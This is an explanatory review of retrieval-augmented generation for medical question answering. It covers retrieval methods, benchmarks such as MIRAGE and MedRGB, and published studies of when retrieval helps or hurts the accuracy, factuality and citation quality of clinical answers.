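# Why a strong language model with retrieval is not enough for reliable clinical question answering, and which added modules help

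## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what clinical questions demand of it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds passages relevant to a question, and a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to write text) answers with those passages in its prompt. Developers of medical software use RAG to answer questions from clinicians, patients and students, drawing on textbooks, research abstracts, treatment guidelines and patient records. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the name for a system that joined a fairly small language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia.

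Retrieval was meant to address two weaknesses of language models. A model's internal knowledge, which it learned in training, goes out of date, and updating it takes more training. Models also invent facts, called hallucinations, that read as fluently as the rest of the answer. Both weaknesses matter more in medicine than in most fields. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) points out that guidelines and drug information change often, and cites an evaluation in which six leading models did badly on questions about newly approved drugs. With retrieval, a hospital could replace a guideline in the index without changing the model, and a doctor could read the cited passage. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) argues for retrieval on these grounds. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh,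 Slavin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same grounds, although it reports only small gains.

There was early evidence that replacing a system's documents could update its answers without retraining. Lewis and colleagues built one index from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another as of December 2018, then asked their system about 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands in between. The system named the right person about 70% of the time with the matching year's index, but only 12% or 4% of the time with the wrong year's, depending on the direction of the mismatch. A system that follows its documents this closely will presumably follow an outdated guideline too. The model was also tiny by today's standards (400 million parameters) and probably had little knowledge of its own that could conflict with the passages, so the result may not carry over to a model that has already learned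 an answer.

The evidence that retrieval reduces invented facts was weaker. Human judges compared pairs of quiz questions, one written with retrieval and one without, and found the retrieval version more factual in 43% of pairs and the other version more factual in 7%. Lewis and colleagues suggested a medical index as a possible application, but warned that no knowledge source is entirely factual.

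### One question through the pipeline

A family doctor might ask, "Can a patient on warfarin take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary infection?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and this antibiotic strengthens its effect, so the combination can cause bleeding. A good answer is to prefer another antibiotic or, if there is none, to watch the INR (the blood test that guides the warfarin dose) closely. Standard RAG answers the question with one search and one call to the model, with no filtering or checking.

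A retrieval system's sources are split into passages before any question arrives. Xiong and colleagues, whose MedRAG toolkit many later studies reuse, kept each abstract from PubMed (the main database of biomedical literature) whole, cut 18 medical textbooks into pieces of at most 1,000 characters, and made each paragraph of StatPearls, an online clinical reference, a separate passage. Together with Wikipedia, these sources came to about 54 million passages. They also attached the article's headings to each StatPearls paragraph. A paragraph that reads "avoid this combination where possible" is useless without the heading that names the drugs. Splitting can also separate related information. If one passage describes the drug interaction and the next gives the advice on INR testing, the search may return only one of them.

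The system then indexes the passages. For keyword search, the index records which words occur in which passages. For search by meaning, a neural network converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the index stores it. When the doctor asks a question, the retriever ranks the stored passages by how well they match the question and returns the k highest-ranked ones, called the top-k. There is no agreed value of k. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used 5, Kim and colleagues 16, and Xiong and colleagues 32.

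The program then pastes these passages into the prompt. The MedRAG template begins with an instruction that casts the model as a medical expert, followed by the passages under the line "Here are the relevant documents", the question, the answer options and a request to think step by step. The template uses this line even when the passages are irrelevant. Finally, the model writes its answer, often with a number after each statement to cite a passage. Standard RAG does not check whether the cited passage supports the statement.

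### How the retriever ranks passages

The oldest method still in wide use is BM25, a keyword formula from the 1990s. It gives a passage $d$ a score for a query $q$ by adding up one term for each query word $t$:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\cdot\frac{f_t}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L_d}{\bar L}\right)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of passages in the collection, $n_t$ the number that contain the word, $f_t$ the word's count in this passage, $L_d$ the passage's length and $\bar L$ the average length. The settings $k_1$ and $b$ are often around 1.2 to 2 and 0.5 to 0.8, respectively.

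The first factor gives rare words more weight. In a collection of a million passages, if "warfarin" occurs in 1,000 and "patient" in 400,000, their weights are about 6.9 and 0.4, so "warfarin" counts about 17 times as much. The second factor increases each time a word is repeated, but by a smaller amount each time. With $k_1$ at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence yields 0.45 and ten yield 0.89, which limits how far a passage can climb the ranking by repeating a drug's name.

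BM25 matches only words. A British source may call the antibiotic "co-trimoxazole" and refer to warfarin by its class, "vitamin K antagonist". Neither drug name in the doctor's question would then add to the passage's score, even if the passage contains the right advice.

Embedding retrieval is meant to fix this. An encoder, which is itself a small language model, turns the question and each passage into vectors, and training arranges the vectors so that texts close in meaning point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

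$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The standard medical example is MedCPT, which Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MedCPT*, trained at the US National Library of Medicine. Of 29 papers on medical RAG that Kim and colleagues surveyed, 28% used it, more than any other retriever. MedCPT has one encoder for queries and another for articles, and learned from 255 million pairs of a PubMed search and an article that users clicked on. Training shows it a batch of such pairs, and for query $q_i$ with clicked article $d_i$ it minimises

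$$-\log\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot d_i)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot d_m)}$$

where the sum runs over all articles in the batch. This number is small only when the clicked article scores well above the articles that belong to other people's searches. (A mirror-image term does the same for articles against queries, and pairs with more clicks weigh more.) MedCPT scores by the plain inner product $q\cdot d$ and not by the cosine. The two agree once every vector has length 1, which is how Nourbakhsh and colleagues stored the passages.

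Jin and colleagues report that a MedCPT search for the gene MAP3K3 also returns articles that mention only MAP3K7. The clinical equivalent would be a passage that looks right but is about a different drug in the same class. In addition, about 79 million of the 87 million distinct searches behind MedCPT's training pairs were keyword queries, which look very little like a 150-word case description.

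Since the two methods fail differently, many systems run both and merge the lists. The scores themselves are on unrelated scales, so adding them makes little sense. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed to throw the scores away and keep only the ranks:

$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r\in R}\frac{1}{k+r(d)}$$

$R$ is the set of ranked lists and $r(d)$ is the position of passage $d$ in list $r$. The constant $k$ is 60 by convention and is unrelated to the k in top-k. Suppose BM25 and MedCPT rank three passages for the warfarin question as follows.

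| Passage | BM25 rank | MedCPT rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: uses the doctor's exact drug names, mostly about dosing | 1 | 8 | 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311 |
| B: describes the interaction and the INR checks | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 |
| C: uses only the British and class names | 40 | 1 | 1/100 + 1/61 = 0.0264 |

Passage B comes out first, although neither retriever ranked it first, because the constant $k=60$ reduces the influence of a high rank from a single retriever. With $k=0$, a single first place would outweigh everything else, and the order would be A, C, B. In pilot experiments by Cormack and colleagues, 60 was close to the best value, and the exact choice hardly mattered.

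### Four kinds of clinical question

How much any of this helps depends on what someone asks. The warfarin problem can turn up in at least four forms.

An exam vignette describes a case and offers several possible answers. For example, a 71-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, on long-term medication, develops bruising a week after treatment for a urinary infection, and the examinee must choose the most likely mechanism. The hard part is working out what the case is about. The words that would find the right passage, such as "warfarin" and "interaction", may not appear in the question, and a single search using the question's full text may return passages about bruising instead.

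A literature question is about what research has found, such as whether co-trimoxazole raises the rate of serious bleeding in people on warfarin. The answer is often in one or a few abstracts, and most of the work is finding them.

The doctor's original question is a guideline or drug question. It needs the current recommendation from an authoritative source, but an older version of the same guideline will match the query just as well as the new one. The case for retrieval is strongest for questions like this because the model's internal knowledge goes out of date fastest in these areas.

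Other clinical questions are about one patient's record, such as what her last INR was and whether anyone has changed her warfarin dose since. No textbook or model contains the answer. The system has to search her notes, laboratory results and prescriptions, put the entries in date order, and combine information that different people recorded in different places.

Most published tests cover only the first two kinds, because exams and abstracts come with answer keys. Six datasets recur. Xiong and colleagues assembled test sets from five, and the sixth is *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025).

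| Dataset | What it contains | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US part) | US medical licensing exam, four options, mostly case vignettes | 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams, four options, short questions | 4,183 |
| MMLU medical subsets | Six subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge, from a general knowledge test, four options | 1,089 |
| MedXpertQA (text part) | Licensing and specialty board exams, ten options | 2,450 |
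| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe questions, each written from a PubMed abstract | 500 |
| BioASQ | Yes or no questions on biomedical literature, from a yearly competition | 618 |

Xiong and colleagues removed the supporting text that comes with the questions in PubMedQA and BioASQ, so a system has to find it. In all five datasets, they also hid the answer options from the search, because doctors don't supply options when they ask a question.

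Zuo and colleagues built MedXpertQA because the older exams had become too easy. OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview had already scored 96% on MedQA, which leaves retrieval almost nothing to improve. They kept 4,460 of 37,543 text and image questions. Among other filters, they dropped any question that one of their weaker screening models answered correctly in all four attempts. Scores on MedXpertQA are therefore low partly because of how the questions were selected, and are a poor guide to how often a model would fail on ordinary clinical questions.

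### The claim and the meaning of reliability

In *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering*, Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) presented MedRGB, a benchmark that gives large language models (LLMs) medical questions together with helpful, irrelevant or deliberately falsified documents. They concluded that "simply relying on LLMs is insufficient for a complete reliable medical system" and asked for "specialized modules that can complement LLMs' strengths while mitigating their weaknesses". Although the first quotation mentions only LLMs, it probably means that a strong model plus standard retrieval is not enough, because nearly all the experiments behind it supplied retrieved documents.

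That is two claims. The first is a finding about seven models, the strongest of them GPT-4o, and newer models could overturn it. The second is a proposed remedy, for which MedRGB offers no direct evidence, since Ngo and colleagues did not compare any system with and without such a module. The finding could be right even if the remedy fails. If a model uses good passages poorly, a retrieval module will not help much, because it improves the passages that reach the model. A verification module, which checks the evidence or the answer and can trigger a correction, another search or a refusal, might help more, provided its own judgments are accurate. A better general model might also do the filtering itself.

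Whether a system is "reliable" depends on four properties, and an answer can have some without the others.

*Factuality* is whether an answer's statements are true. Kim and colleagues had medical experts judge each statement. *Completeness* is whether the answer includes everything it must, which they assessed using lists of "must-have" statements. For example, "Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen the effect of warfarin" is true, but an answer that says only this omits the INR check and the alternative antibiotic, and a doctor who trusts it could be worse off.

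*Faithfulness* is whether the retrieved passages support the answer, whereas factuality is whether the answer is true. An answer copied accurately from a withdrawn guideline can be faithful but false. If a model ignores useless passages and answers correctly from internal knowledge, its answer is factual but unfaithful, and a doctor who opens the citation will find no support for it. Lewis and colleagues counted it as an advantage that their system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer, on one general-knowledge dataset. In a clinic, doctors would benefit from the extra correct answers but could not check them against the retrieved documents.

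The last property is *abstention*, which means declining to answer when the evidence or the model's confidence is insufficient. MedRGB tests it by adding "Insufficient Information" to the answer options. Most exam-style evaluations don't allow abstention, and the MedRAG prompt instructs the model to give a definite answer. In a multiple-choice test of this kind, a lucky guess counts as much as a well-supported answer.

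## Comparisons of accuracy with and without retrieval

The simplest test of retrieval is to compare a model's scores on the same questions with and without retrieved passages. The size of the difference this test can show depends heavily on how good the model already is.

Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly without retrieval. Retrieval then rescues a share $g$ of its misses and spoils a share $h$ of its hits. The new accuracy is $a(1-h)+(1-a)g$, so the net change is

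$$\Delta=(1-a)\,g-a\,h$$

Suppose retrieval corrects 30% of the answers a model would otherwise get wrong and introduces errors in 5% of those it would get right. For a model with accuracy $a=0.55$ without retrieval, the change is $0.45\times0.30-0.55\times0.05=0.108$, a gain of almost 11 points. For a model that starts at $a=0.92$, it is $0.08\times0.30-0.92\times0.05=-0.022$, a loss of about 2 points. With the same two rates, researchers testing the first model would recommend retrieval, while those testing the second would advise against it.

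Retrieval leaves accuracy unchanged ($\Delta=0$) when $g/h=a/(1-a)$. If accuracy without retrieval is 0.55, retrieval breaks even when it corrects wrong answers at about 1.2 times the rate at which it makes right answers wrong. At 0.92, the required ratio is 11.5, and even a perfect system could add only 8 percentage points.

In practice, $g$ and $h$ will change as models improve. A strong model's remaining errors are probably harder to correct, but a strong model may also be better at ignoring a useless passage. Most studies report only the net change, $\Delta$, which implies that $g$ is at least $\Delta/(1-a)$ but does not distinguish between outcomes that would matter differently to a hospital. At $a=0.92$, a net change of zero could mean that no answers changed, or that 4.6% of all answers went from wrong to right and another 4.6% went from right to wrong.

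### Exam questions and literature questions

The best-known figure in this literature, a gain of up to 18%, comes from MIRAGE, the 2024 benchmark that Xiong and colleagues built from five of the datasets listed earlier. The 18% is a relative gain for GPT-3.5, whose average accuracy rose 10.9 points, from 60.7% to 71.6%. That was the largest gain among six models. The smallest was half a point, for PMC-LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter biomedical model.

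*MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) reports much the same comparison on the same five datasets, with a different retriever and a newer model, GPT-4o. The table shows these results alongside the MIRAGE results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each cell gives the percentage correct without and then with retrieval.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU medical subsets (exam) | 72.9 → 75.5 | 89.4 → 87.2 | 93.1 → 92.5 |
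| MedQA (exam) | 65.0 → 66.6 | 84.0 → 82.8 | 86.5 → 89.3 |
| MedMCQA (exam) | 55.3 → 58.0 | 69.9 → 66.7 | 76.2 → 75.8 |
| PubMedQA (literature) | 36.0 → 67.4 | 39.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 78.3 |
| BioASQ (literature) | 74.3 → 90.3 | 84.3 → 92.6 | 88.1 → 90.5 |
| Average | 60.7 → 71.6 | 73.4 → 80.0 | 80.2 → 85.2 |

With retrieval, GPT-4's average accuracy rose by 6.5 points, 6.2 of which came from PubMedQA. Its accuracy fell on all three exams, although the MedQA drop is small enough to be noise. GPT-4o's results followed the same pattern except on MedQA, where it gained 2.8 points. GPT-4o answered 86.5% of MedQA questions correctly without retrieval, so retrieval must have corrected at least 21% of its wrong answers. If retrieval also turned 3% of its right answers wrong, it must have corrected about 40% of the wrong ones.

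PubMedQA results differ so much because each question comes from one abstract, which is normally in the index. Without that abstract, a model has to guess how a single study came out, and GPT-4's 39.6% is not far above the 33% expected from random guessing among yes, no and maybe. When the abstract is retrieved, the model can consult it to answer the question. PubMedQA is therefore a fair test of looking up research findings, which doctors do need to do, but a poor guide to how retrieval affects accuracy on exam vignettes.

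The choice of documents matters at least as much. When Xiong and colleagues let GPT-3.5 search only StatPearls, the online clinical reference, using BM25, its BioASQ score fell from 74.3% to 60.4%. Retrieval must have spoiled at least 19% of its correct answers. With PubMed in place of StatPearls, the score rose to 88.5%. So a good clinical reference was worse than nothing for questions about research literature. (Li and Zhu have a result that fits less neatly. A general-domain collection still took GPT-3.5 from 36.7% to 57.4% on PubMedQA. Some of the gain on that dataset may come from passages that push a model to commit to yes or no, whatever they contain.)

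The meta-analysis usually cited for a single summary number pooled biomedical studies and found an odds ratio of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that retrieval works. An odds ratio of 1.35 means that retrieval multiplies the odds of a correct answer, $a/(1-a)$ for accuracy $a$, by 1.35. That would raise a model's accuracy from 55% to 62%, or from 92% to 94%.

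The interval is narrow, but it describes an average over very different tasks, models and document collections. In the MIRAGE results for GPT-4 alone, the odds ratio ranges from 0.81 on the MMLU medical subsets to 3.7 on PubMedQA. Anyone planning a particular system would learn more from the single comparison closest to that system than from the pooled figure.

### A large study that found little benefit

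The most direct challenge to the positive results came from Nourbakhsh and colleagues, who concluded in June 2026 that retrieval typically changed scores by only 1 to 2 points. They tested five open-weight models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on ten datasets. They paired each of four retrievers (BM25, an older keyword formula called TF-IDF, MedCPT, and a fusion of BM25 and MedCPT) with each of four document collections: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers, and doctors' replies to patients on the website HealthCareMagic.

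Their own results on exam questions are less favorable to retrieval. The table shows average accuracy over MedQA, MedMCQA and the MMLU medical subsets.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval, worst to best collection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7 | 68.6 to 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 79.7 to 81.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 77.3 to 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4 | 82.3 to 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6 | 84.0 to 84.9 |

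Retrieval lowered the average in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and collection. The three small models lost between 2 and 7 points.

The scores without retrieval look suspicious, though. Llama-3.1-8B got 83.8% on MedQA, while Kim and colleagues reported 67.2% on that exam for a model of the same size. For Qwen2.5-72B a direct check is possible, because Li and Zhu tested it too. They measured 55.6% on MedQA without retrieval and Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured 81.9%, a 26-point disagreement about one model on one exam. (Li and Zhu's figure may well be the one that is off, since it looks low for a model that large.)

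Some results within the study are also odd. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.7% on MedQA, while a Qwen2.5 model ten times larger scored 81.9%. Llama-3.1-70B scored 81.1% on MedQA with medical textbooks and 91.7% with Yahoo Answers, though Yahoo Answers is unlikely to be the better source for a medical licensing exam. Some other factor, perhaps the wording of the prompt or the way the program extracts the chosen option, probably affects these scores more than retrieval does.

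An inflated baseline would also make retrieval look worse than it is. Suppose retrieval corrects 30% of the answers the model would otherwise get wrong, but introduces errors in 8% of those it would otherwise get right. Accuracy would rise by 4.5 percentage points from a baseline of 67.2%, but fall by 1.8 points from a baseline of 83.8%.

Still, the direction of the result for small models is probably right, because other studies found the same direction with much lower baselines. In MIRAGE, Llama2 fell from 47.8% to 44.9% on MedQA with retrieval, and two biomedical models fell by about 2 points from similar starting scores. A lack of room for improvement cannot explain these losses. At $a=0.48$, retrieval breaks even when the share of wrong answers it corrects is slightly smaller than the share of correct answers it spoils, and for these models it corrected too few to break even.

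Scoring is the problem with open-ended questions. Nourbakhsh and colleagues relied mainly on ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference answer in the same order, allowing gaps. Suppose the reference is "avoid this antibiotic in patients taking warfarin". The answer "do not avoid this antibiotic in patients taking warfarin" could cause a hemorrhage, but it scores 0.88 out of 1 because it shares seven words with the reference in order. The answer "choose another drug because bleeding risk rises" is good advice but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

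The largest average gain from retrieval was 1.2 ROUGE-L points out of 100. But the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B without retrieval was also 1.2 points, and Mistral-7B scored slightly higher than Qwen2.5-72B. Since ROUGE-L scores barely differ between models that differ tenfold in size, the small gains don't show that retrieval makes no difference to answer quality. The one clear gain was on open-ended BioASQ questions with PubMed as the collection, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 21.7 to 27.4. This matches the multiple-choice results for literature questions.

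Word-overlap scores can also overstate the benefit of retrieval. *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization* (Muhetaer, Yusupu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 on Chinese patients' questions about cancer, with retrieval from about 59,000 online consultations. The reference answers were doctors' replies from the same dataset. Retrieval raised ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, by 12.6%, but raised BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, by only 1.5%. Much of the ROUGE-1 gain may come from imitating how doctors on the site write. Retrieval probably improved the content too, since experts also rated the answers with retrieval as more accurate.

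Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute the weak gains mostly to how models use evidence. Their main support is a test on 100 PubMedQA questions for which another model had judged the retrieved passages sufficient. With BM25, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 41% to 66%, but Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 38% to 35%. With 100 questions, each figure could be off by almost 10 points either way. Li and Zhu got 69.2% from the same Qwen model on PubMedQA with ordinary retrieval, so its poor result here may be partly due to the test setup. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also note that their experiments do not directly measure whether a model used the passages.

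### Guideline questions and single diseases

The results look completely different when the questions are about a particular guideline. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, wrote 85 questions in German about two national guidelines, one on narrowing of the carotid artery and one on acute stroke. They split the guidelines into 770 passages and gave the model the top five for each question. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist, who did not know which system had produced which answer, graded the results. GPT-4o-mini went from 17 correct answers to 49, or from 20.0% to 57.6%, and its share of wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. (The rest were "inaccurate", meaning incomplete or slightly off but unlikely to lead to harm.)

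That is an odds ratio of about 5.4, and it means that with retrieval the model correctly answered at least 47% of the questions it had failed without it. This small model was the only one Vach and colleagues tested without retrieval, so their study does not show how much a stronger model would have gained from retrieval. With retrieval, the best of their four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave fully correct answers to only 70.6% of the questions.

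A similar comparison for neurology, *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, used 130 questions based on American guidelines, each asked four times. GPT-4o's correct answers rose from 60% to 87% when it could search the documents, and its incorrect answers fell from 12% to 4%. The same model gained at most 2.8 points on exams in Li and Zhu's tests.

The contrast is even sharper for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost accuracy on exams with every collection that Nourbakhsh and colleagues tried. But *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) found that retrieval doubled the model's accuracy, from 35% to 71%, on 59 questions about US guidelines on preventive care. The model also did better with three retrieved passages than with the entire guideline document in its prompt, which gave 54%. *RAG-X* marked answers leniently, counting one as correct if its score for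 similarity of meaning was high enough. On word overlap, the whole document scored very slightly higher than retrieval (0.34 against 0.32). Retrieval was much better than no retrieval on both measures.

Since the models are the same, these contrasts probably come from differences in what the questions require. A guideline question often has its answer in one passage, in nearly the same words, and it may require details that a model is unlikely to have memorized. In the German oral cancer study by Vollmer and colleagues, 17 of 50 questions were about the strength of a recommendation or the grade of evidence behind it. An exam vignette, by contrast, mainly requires recognizing what is wrong with the patient, and a strong model can already supply the textbook fact that follows.

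This fits with the findings of Vach and colleagues, one of whom sorted the 50 wrong answers from the four systems with retrieval. In 40 cases the search had failed to retrieve the right information, for example because it confused carotid artery surgery with stenting, or because the program had turned a table into unreadable text. Only 8 were failures to reason from adequate passages. Vach and colleagues therefore recommend work on retrieval, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues recommend work on how models use evidence. Both could be right about their own questions, because when a passage states the answer outright, the main difficulty is finding it.

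Some guideline questions are easier. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (Wang and Chen, 2026) turned American Heart Association (AHA) recommendations into questions, and GPT-4o-mini, which scored 20% on the German guidelines, got 94% of them right without retrieval. Precision was 1.00 and recall equalled accuracy, which suggests that nearly every question had the same correct answer, so a model that always agreed would have scored close to 100%.

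However, retrieval does not always help with guidelines or narrow specialties. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* tested ten models on the AHA's 2021 advice on preventing heart-valve infections and found no statistically significant gain from retrieval. GPT-4o had scored 80% without retrieval in an earlier study by the same group, so the models' training data may have covered this guideline fairly well.

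In ophthalmology, experts rated answers as more accurate without retrieval. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation* used 100 questions of the kind patients ask. With retrieval, the average accuracy rating of the answers fell from 3.52 to 3.23, while the rating for how well they cited evidence rose from 1.86 to 2.48. About 98% of the roughly 68,000 documents in the index were abstracts from ophthalmology journals, and only 24 were practice guidelines. Research abstracts are probably a poor source for everyday questions about eye problems, even though they are easy to cite.

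### Comparisons with newer models

Most of the models above are from 2023 and 2024. *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* reports that GPT-5 scores 95.6% on MedQA without retrieval. For retrieval to break even at that accuracy, the share of wrong answers it corrects would have to be about 22 times the share of correct answers it spoils. Studies that use weak models still report significant gains from retrieval on MedQA. In *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026), which ran everything on a single consumer graphics card, the best pipeline reached 60.5%, 35 points below GPT-5 without retrieval.

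The oral cancer study is the best evidence on how model strength matters when the questions stay the same. Vollmer and colleagues tested five models on 50 questions, with and without access to the German guideline. Their pipeline added one step to standard RAG, in which a second model re-ranked the 20 best passages and kept five. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the tested models, compared each answer with a reference answer, rated its accuracy from 1 to 5, and flagged invented or contradicted facts as hallucinations.

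| Model | Change in accuracy rating | Answers with hallucinations, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.94 | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +0.86 | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.72 | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.36 (not significant) | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5 | +0.30 (not significant) | 28% → 4% |

The accuracy gains shrink as the models get stronger, as expected from the break-even formula. GPT-5 had little room to improve, and its rating rose from about 4.2 to 4.5 out of 5. But hallucinations fell sharply for every model, including GPT-5. An average rating can miss much of what retrieval does for a strong model, because an answer may be right on the main point and still include an invented detail that a doctor could act on.

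The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. The three surgeons who also rated the answers could tell which ones had used the guideline 98.5% of the time, even after Vollmer and colleagues had removed the citations, so the human ratings were effectively unblinded. The automated judge may also have favored answers that sound like the guideline. The reference answers came from a 2021 version of the guideline, so the judge might also have flagged answers for giving newer advice. In an earlier round, human reviewers had found hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, while the judge later found them in 36%. Automated judges tend to favor long answers, but that bias would have worked against retrieval here, because the answers with retrieval were much shorter (264 words on average, against 484).

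Wang and Chen also used questions drawn from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of clinical trials. Without retrieval, GPT-5 answered 67.8% of them correctly and GPT-4o-mini 60.3%. Wang and Chen report that supplying the top three articles from a PubMed search raised accuracy by 23%. But PubMed also lists Cochrane reviews, so the search could have returned the abstract on which a question was based.

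Without retrieval, GPT-5's accuracy on these questions rose with the number of times the review had been cited, from 59% for reviews with fewer than 10 citations to 79% for those with more than 100. If models are less accurate when the evidence is obscure, retrieval should be most useful for rare problems, even with a strong model.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, tested this most directly. They collected 53,617 published case reports, which describe unusual patients, and picked recent ones that few other papers had cited. GPT-5.2 turned each of these into a question that gives the patient's history up to the key decision and asks what to do next. Another model then changed details such as the patient's age and added irrelevant illnesses, and physicians kept 639 questions that they judged realistic. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly without retrieval, and the best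 result with retrieved case reports was 82%. Retrieval must therefore have corrected at least 59% of the wrong answers, a higher minimum than for GPT-4o-mini on the German guidelines. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is the newest model in these comparisons.

The 82% is probably optimistic for real practice, because the search covered the same reports that the questions came from. A doctor with an unusual patient may not find a published case that matches so closely and contains the right answer. GPT-5.2 also graded the answers, including its own, although physicians agreed with 93% of its grades in a sample of 100. Even when Lee and colleagues skipped the search and gave the models the exact report behind each question, the models made a significant number of errors.

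## Expert review of each stage of the pipeline

An accuracy comparison shows whether retrieval helped, but not which step failed. The search may have missed the right passage, the model may not have used it, or the model may have used it but left out the key advice. Few studies separate these cases. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 evaluations of retrieval systems in health care. Only 47 assessed the retrieved passages separately from the answers, and only 12 checked whether the citations were correct.

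Kim and colleagues published the most detailed check of this kind in November 2025. They took 100 questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service and 100 case questions in the style of the US licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered every question with and without retrieval, which produced 800 answers. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgments about the passages, the citations and the answers. About 70% of these judgments match a passage with a statement or a reference, and all of them are based on the same 200 questions, so the study is smaller than it first appears.

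The setup was standard RAG. MedCPT searched PubMed, StatPearls, medical textbooks, Wikipedia and about 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines, and the models received the top 16 passages.

### What the search found and what the models cited

The experts measured everything against "must-have" statements, the facts that a correct answer has to contain. There were 1,925, or nearly ten per question. The patient questions came with lists of these statements, and GPT-4o extracted those for the exam questions from expert-written explanations. A passage counted as relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one must-have statement.

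Three measures describe the search. Precision at k is the share of the top k passages that are relevant. The miss rate at k is the share of questions for which none of the top k passages is relevant. Coverage at k is the share of must-have statements that at least one of the top k passages supports. Suppose the warfarin question has three must-have statements: the antibiotic raises the risk of bleeding, another antibiotic is preferable, and the patient needs INR checks if the first antibiotic is used anyway. If 4 of the top 16 passages describe the bleeding risk and the other 12 support none of the statements, precision is 25% and coverage is 33%. The question does not count as a miss, even though the passages lack two of the three statements the doctor needs.

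That example is close to the average result.

| Top 16 passages | Patient questions | Exam questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Miss rate | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Coverage | 40% | 26% | 33% |

Passing fewer passages to the model would not have solved the problem, because the highest-ranked passage was irrelevant for 63% of patient questions and 82% of exam questions. The top 16 passages included relevant ones for many of these questions, but the model then received 12 or 13 irrelevant passages along with 3 or 4 relevant ones.

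The models then chose poorly from this mixture. GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question, so 41% of the passages it cited were relevant, and it used 49% of the relevant passages available. This was better than picking the same number of passages at random, which would have given about 22% and 28%.

Failed retrieval explains some of this apparent failure of selection. For the 31% of questions where retrieval found no relevant passage, any retrieved passage that GPT-4o cited had to be irrelevant, and the model's error was to cite one at all. If it cited as many passages for these questions as for the others, they account for about 1.4 of its 2.6 irrelevant citations per question.

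Llama-3.1-8B cited fewer passages, 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant per question, and missed about two thirds of the relevant ones. About 38% of its references were not among the retrieved passages, and Kim and colleagues could not verify 77% of those. Many had invented titles or authors. For GPT-4o, the corresponding figures were 10% and 13%.

### What happened to the answers

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were entirely factual fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's share fell by 1 point from 39.5%. The share of individual statements that were true fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. Answers contained about 20 statements on average, so GPT-4o's drop means roughly one extra false statement in every three answers.

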